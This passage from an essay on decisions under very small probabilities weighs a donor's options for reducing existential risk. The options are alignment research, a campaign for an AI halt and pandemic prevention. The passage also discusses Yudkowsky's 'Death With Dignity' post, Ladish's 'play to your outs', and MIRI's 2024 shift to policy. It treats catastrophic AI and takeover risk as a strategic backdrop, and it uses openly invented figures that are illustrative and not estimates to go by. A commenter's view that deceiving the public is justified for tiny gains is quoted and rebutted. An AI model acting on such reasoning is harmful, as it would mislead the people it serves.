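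Lewis proposes one in a million as a cautious limit. He thinks nobody should reject a project merely because its chance of success is small if that chance is above the limit, though he allows that something different may apply at one in 10⁶⁰. He also shows that whether a risk seems negligible depends on how people divide it up. By his rough estimate, crossing a British road once without looking adds about eight in a million to your chance of serious injury. Buffon would let you ignore that, but if you did it every day for 50 years, the chance would come to about 14%.

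A pilot's briefing takes a few minutes, whereas the donor may be giving up a career or a fortune. That difference can justify treating the two cases differently, but an expected value calculation already accounts for it. Suppose a measure removes a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that would kill 150 people. It saves an expected 0.00015 lives per flight. A country willing to spend $10 million to save a life should pay up to $1,500 per flight for it, or $10 a passenger. If the measure costs $100 a passenger, the country should reject it as poor value, without needing a special rule about small probabilities.

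The better reply is that engineers have measured the odds. Airlines make millions of flights a year, and astronomers can count craters. One of Lewis's readers suggested that this is the difference between a sensible long shot and a mugging. A chance of one in a trillion would be acceptable if it came from a well-tested model of asteroid impacts, but a made-up chance of one in 1,000 might not be. Lewis agrees that the weakness of the evidence matters, but he would account for it by lowering the estimate, if necessary by several orders of magnitude as Karnofsky's adjustment does, and then take the lower figure at face value. If a donor's estimate is one in a million after this correction, Lewis sees no further reason to treat it as zero, though she may well find a better use for the money.

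## Choosing what to work on when the chance looks low

A donor willing to act on a one-in-a-million chance still has to ask what else her money could do. Yudkowsky's rule implies that, however large the payoff, she should prefer any plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of achieving the same thing.

The rule needs adjusting if the plans cost different amounts. A one-in-a-million chance for $1,000 buys her ten times as much chance per dollar as a one-in-a-thousand chance for $10 million. She also needs a better plan to switch to, which Yudkowsky expects her to find. If she can't find one, she has to compare the plan with a project that has a different goal, such as distributing mosquito nets, and then the size of the payoff matters again.

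### Three ways to spend $10 million

Suppose the donor thinks humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe this century. She has $10 million and wants to raise the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe of any kind. The numbers that follow are invented.

She could fund technical alignment research. She thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is too hard to solve with the present effort but solvable with a larger one. If so, her money would raise the chance of a solution by one in 4,000. The research might also help people build dangerous AI sooner, so she lowers her estimate of the benefit.

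She could instead fund a campaign for an international halt to AI development. She thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will otherwise cause a catastrophe that a halt would prevent, and that her money would raise the chance of a halt by one in 5,000. The campaign could backfire, for instance by driving development to less careful countries.

Her last option is preventing engineered pandemics, which she thinks have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. Her money would remove a five-hundredth of that risk, or 20 in a million. But people who escape the pandemic still have to survive AI, which halves the benefit.

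| Option | Gain | Loss from side effects | Net gain per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 50 in a million | 10 in a million | 40 in a million |
| Campaign for a halt | 80 in a million | 20 in a million | 60 in a million |
| Preventing pandemics | 10 in a million | none | 10 in a million |

The campaign ranks first, but small changes to the estimates would put research ahead. That would happen if the $10 million raised the chance of a halt by only one in 7,000, or if the chance that extra research could solve the problem were 30% instead of 20%. Nobody can estimate these chances that precisely, so the donor has little reason to be confident in her choice between research and the campaign. She can be somewhat more confident in ranking pandemics last, since preventing them would have to be six times as effective as estimated to match the campaign.

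The ranking also depends on what she means by success. A halt avoids a catastrophe but doesn't produce safe general AI. If she wants safe general AI, and thinks there is only a 70% chance that people would go on to build it after a halt, the campaign's gain falls to 56 in a million. Subtracting side effects leaves 36 in a million, slightly less than the gain from research.

Pessimism about AI also weakens the case for preventing pandemics, because AI would probably kill the people saved. If a donor lowers her estimate of humanity's chance of surviving AI from 50% to 5%, preventing pandemics adds only one in a million to humanity's chance of survival. (The people saved would still gain some years, which matters more if she counts only people alive today.) Her best choice depends on why she is pessimistic. If she now thinks there is only a 2% chance that more research could solve alignment,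 research does more harm than good in this example, while the campaign is at least as valuable as before. If she has also lost hope in politics, the campaign may do more harm than good too.

Dividing every gain and loss by 1,000 would leave the options in the same order but change whether any is worth funding. With the current numbers, the campaign saves an expected 480,000 people alive today at about $21 each, which is suspiciously cheap. At a thousandth of the effect, saving each life would cost about $21,000, several times what GiveWell's top charities need to save one.

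### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but a colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that nearly everything else in the post was sincere. Yudkowsky expected humanity to fail. He knew of no alignment plan he thought could work, and he expected that if one careful company held back, another would destroy the world a year or so later.

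This creates a problem of motivation. On the logistic curve, doubling a chance that is close to zero leaves it close to zero, so people who care only about whether humanity survives may see no point in trying. Yudkowsky proposed that they aim to raise humanity's log-odds of survival instead, and he called this quantity dignity. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit:

dignity in bits = log₂(odds after the project ÷ odds before it)

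Choosing between two AI projects by their log-odds of success gives the same answer as choosing by probability, because the log-odds rise whenever the probability does. But log-odds make progress easier to see when the chance of success is very low.

Bits are a poor guide to how much anyone should sacrifice, though. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million is a gain of one bit, and so is raising it from 33% to 50%, but the second adds about 170,000 times as much probability. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance seemed to be around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

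Many readers disliked the post. In one of the most prominent replies, a reader said that the new goal amounted to giving up and that they didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for survival. Another reader reported the opposite effect, having decided to work on alignment after realising that the experts had no solution. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* mentions a leading alignment researcher who was demotivated by hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. These anecdotes mostly suggest that people respond differently to pessimism.

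Ladish also objected to the name "dying with dignity." People normally use the phrase for terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, so it suggests accepting death, whereas Yudkowsky wanted people to keep working. Yudkowsky explicitly said dignity didn't mean abandoning a hopeless fight, since that wouldn't raise anybody's odds.

Desperate people might also have done something reckless. Yudkowsky tried to prevent this by arguing that lying and other unethical schemes would not save the world. One commenter replied that people should break ethical rules if doing so improved the odds by even one in 100,000. But nobody can measure an effect that small. Someone who deceives the public to raise the odds by one in 100,000 must be sure that the eventual scandal won't lower them by two in 100,000. Another commenter thought that most people get even the direction of such effects wrong.

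Another option is to give up altogether. The colleague who explained the post imagined someone spending their remaining years on sudoku and Netflix. He thought that would be reasonable if hard work could only raise humanity's chance from one in an absurdly large number to five in that number, but that one in 100, though dire, was far too high a chance to abandon. An alignment researcher replied that anyone who really believed Yudkowsky's odds might sensibly quit, because few people would give up a large part of their lives for an astronomically small improvement in the future. Both could be right, since one in 100 is not astronomically small.

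### Playing to your outs

Ladish's alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she plays safely. She has a better chance if she works out which cards could still win her the game, called her outs, and plays as if she will draw one. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a more encouraging name.

Several readers pointed out that a card player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. Someone who believes she has found the only way out may ruin other ways out that she hasn't noticed. One reader expected that a hundred people who each played to their own outs would often work against one another. Another worried that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many sensible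 ones. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, which only partly addresses the worry.

Acting as if an unlikely assumption were true can also distort the calculation. In a hypothetical case, a plan raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points if all its assumptions hold, and otherwise lowers it by a tenth of a point because it wastes people and goodwill. Each assumption is independent and has a 10% chance of being true.

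| Number of assumptions | Chance that all hold | Expected effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +0.91 points |
| 2 | 1% | +0.001 points |
| 3 | 0.1% | −0.09 points |

The scheme is excellent with one assumption, nearly worthless with two and harmful with three. But someone who acts as if it will work expects a gain of ten points in all three cases. She might assume that general AI is thirty years away, then that the leading company will listen to her, then that her favourite method will work, each time telling herself that we are all doomed otherwise. Yudkowsky warned in his post that even if it made sense to stake everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do so only once, and that people who reason this way usually don't count how often they have done it.

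Ladish anticipated the objection and told readers not to rely on unlikely assumptions just because they are comforting. But he thought it was legitimate to work on one thing that has to go right for humanity to survive, even if the other necessary things are unlikely. That seems correct, because if every plan requires governments to act sensibly, the chance that they will do so reduces the value of every plan by the same factor and can't change which is best. An assumption that only the favourite plan needs should count against that plan alone.

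### MIRI's change of course

MIRI's leaders have faced this kind of choice themselves. In 2014, Soares reportedly gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperation impressed him, then more pessimistic again as the political situation worsened. His colleagues didn't all agree with him or with Yudkowsky. When MIRI surveyed its researchers in about 2021, only five answered. They put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 2% to 34%.

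During 2023 and 2024, MIRI moved from technical research towards policy and public communication. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* attributes the move to its leaders becoming more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. The hope was only relative, so MIRI could prefer working towards a halt without thinking one was likely. Time was a large part of the argument. MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and it wants a halt that lasts long enough for people to find a realistic way forward.

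In May 2024, MIRI (2024) gave its objective as "Shut it Down", that is, to persuade the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide. It kept some alignment research, but much less, and set up a team to study the technical side of governance. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 50% but doesn't consider it inevitable. He still wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose systems and let researchers continue with narrower ones, such as AI for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

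People who think alignment is more tractable have good reason to disagree. Shah expects AI systems to speed up safety research, and automated researchers have since reduced all ten of the faults that Chen and colleagues gave them. Neither point shows that anyone can align a superintelligence, but someone who finds them encouraging might put the chance that more research could solve the problem at 40%, double the donor's estimate. Research would then add 90 in a million, well above what the campaign would add. Even at MIRI in 2022, the colleague who explained Yudkowsky's post thought a crucial positive surprise was most likely to come from alignment research.

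A halt also looks doubtful. Amodei considers one infeasible, and the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, while much of the companies' work continued. MIRI can reply that those pauses were voluntary, and that it is asking for a treaty because it doesn't expect companies to stop by themselves. It can also argue that money achieves more where few others are spending it. AI companies pay for alignment research, but they are unlikely to pay for a campaign to shut them down.

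It is less clear whether MIRI is the right organisation for the job. One reader welcomed *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and agreed that people have to slow AI down if they can't speed up alignment research enough. But the reader wondered whether MIRI's staff, probably hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, could learn policy and outreach, which may take quite different skills. A mathematician who is excellent at alignment research but bad at lobbying might do more good by staying with the research, even if the average dollar does more good when spent on pushing for a halt.

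In a reply under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone apparently from MIRI concedes that outsiders can't judge its future projects by its past ones, because it intends to try new things. They suggest treating the 2025 book and the publicity around it as some evidence that MIRI can succeed at unfamiliar work. That is reasonable evidence that MIRI can get attention, but a donor also has to estimate how much the attention raises the chance that governments will agree to stop.
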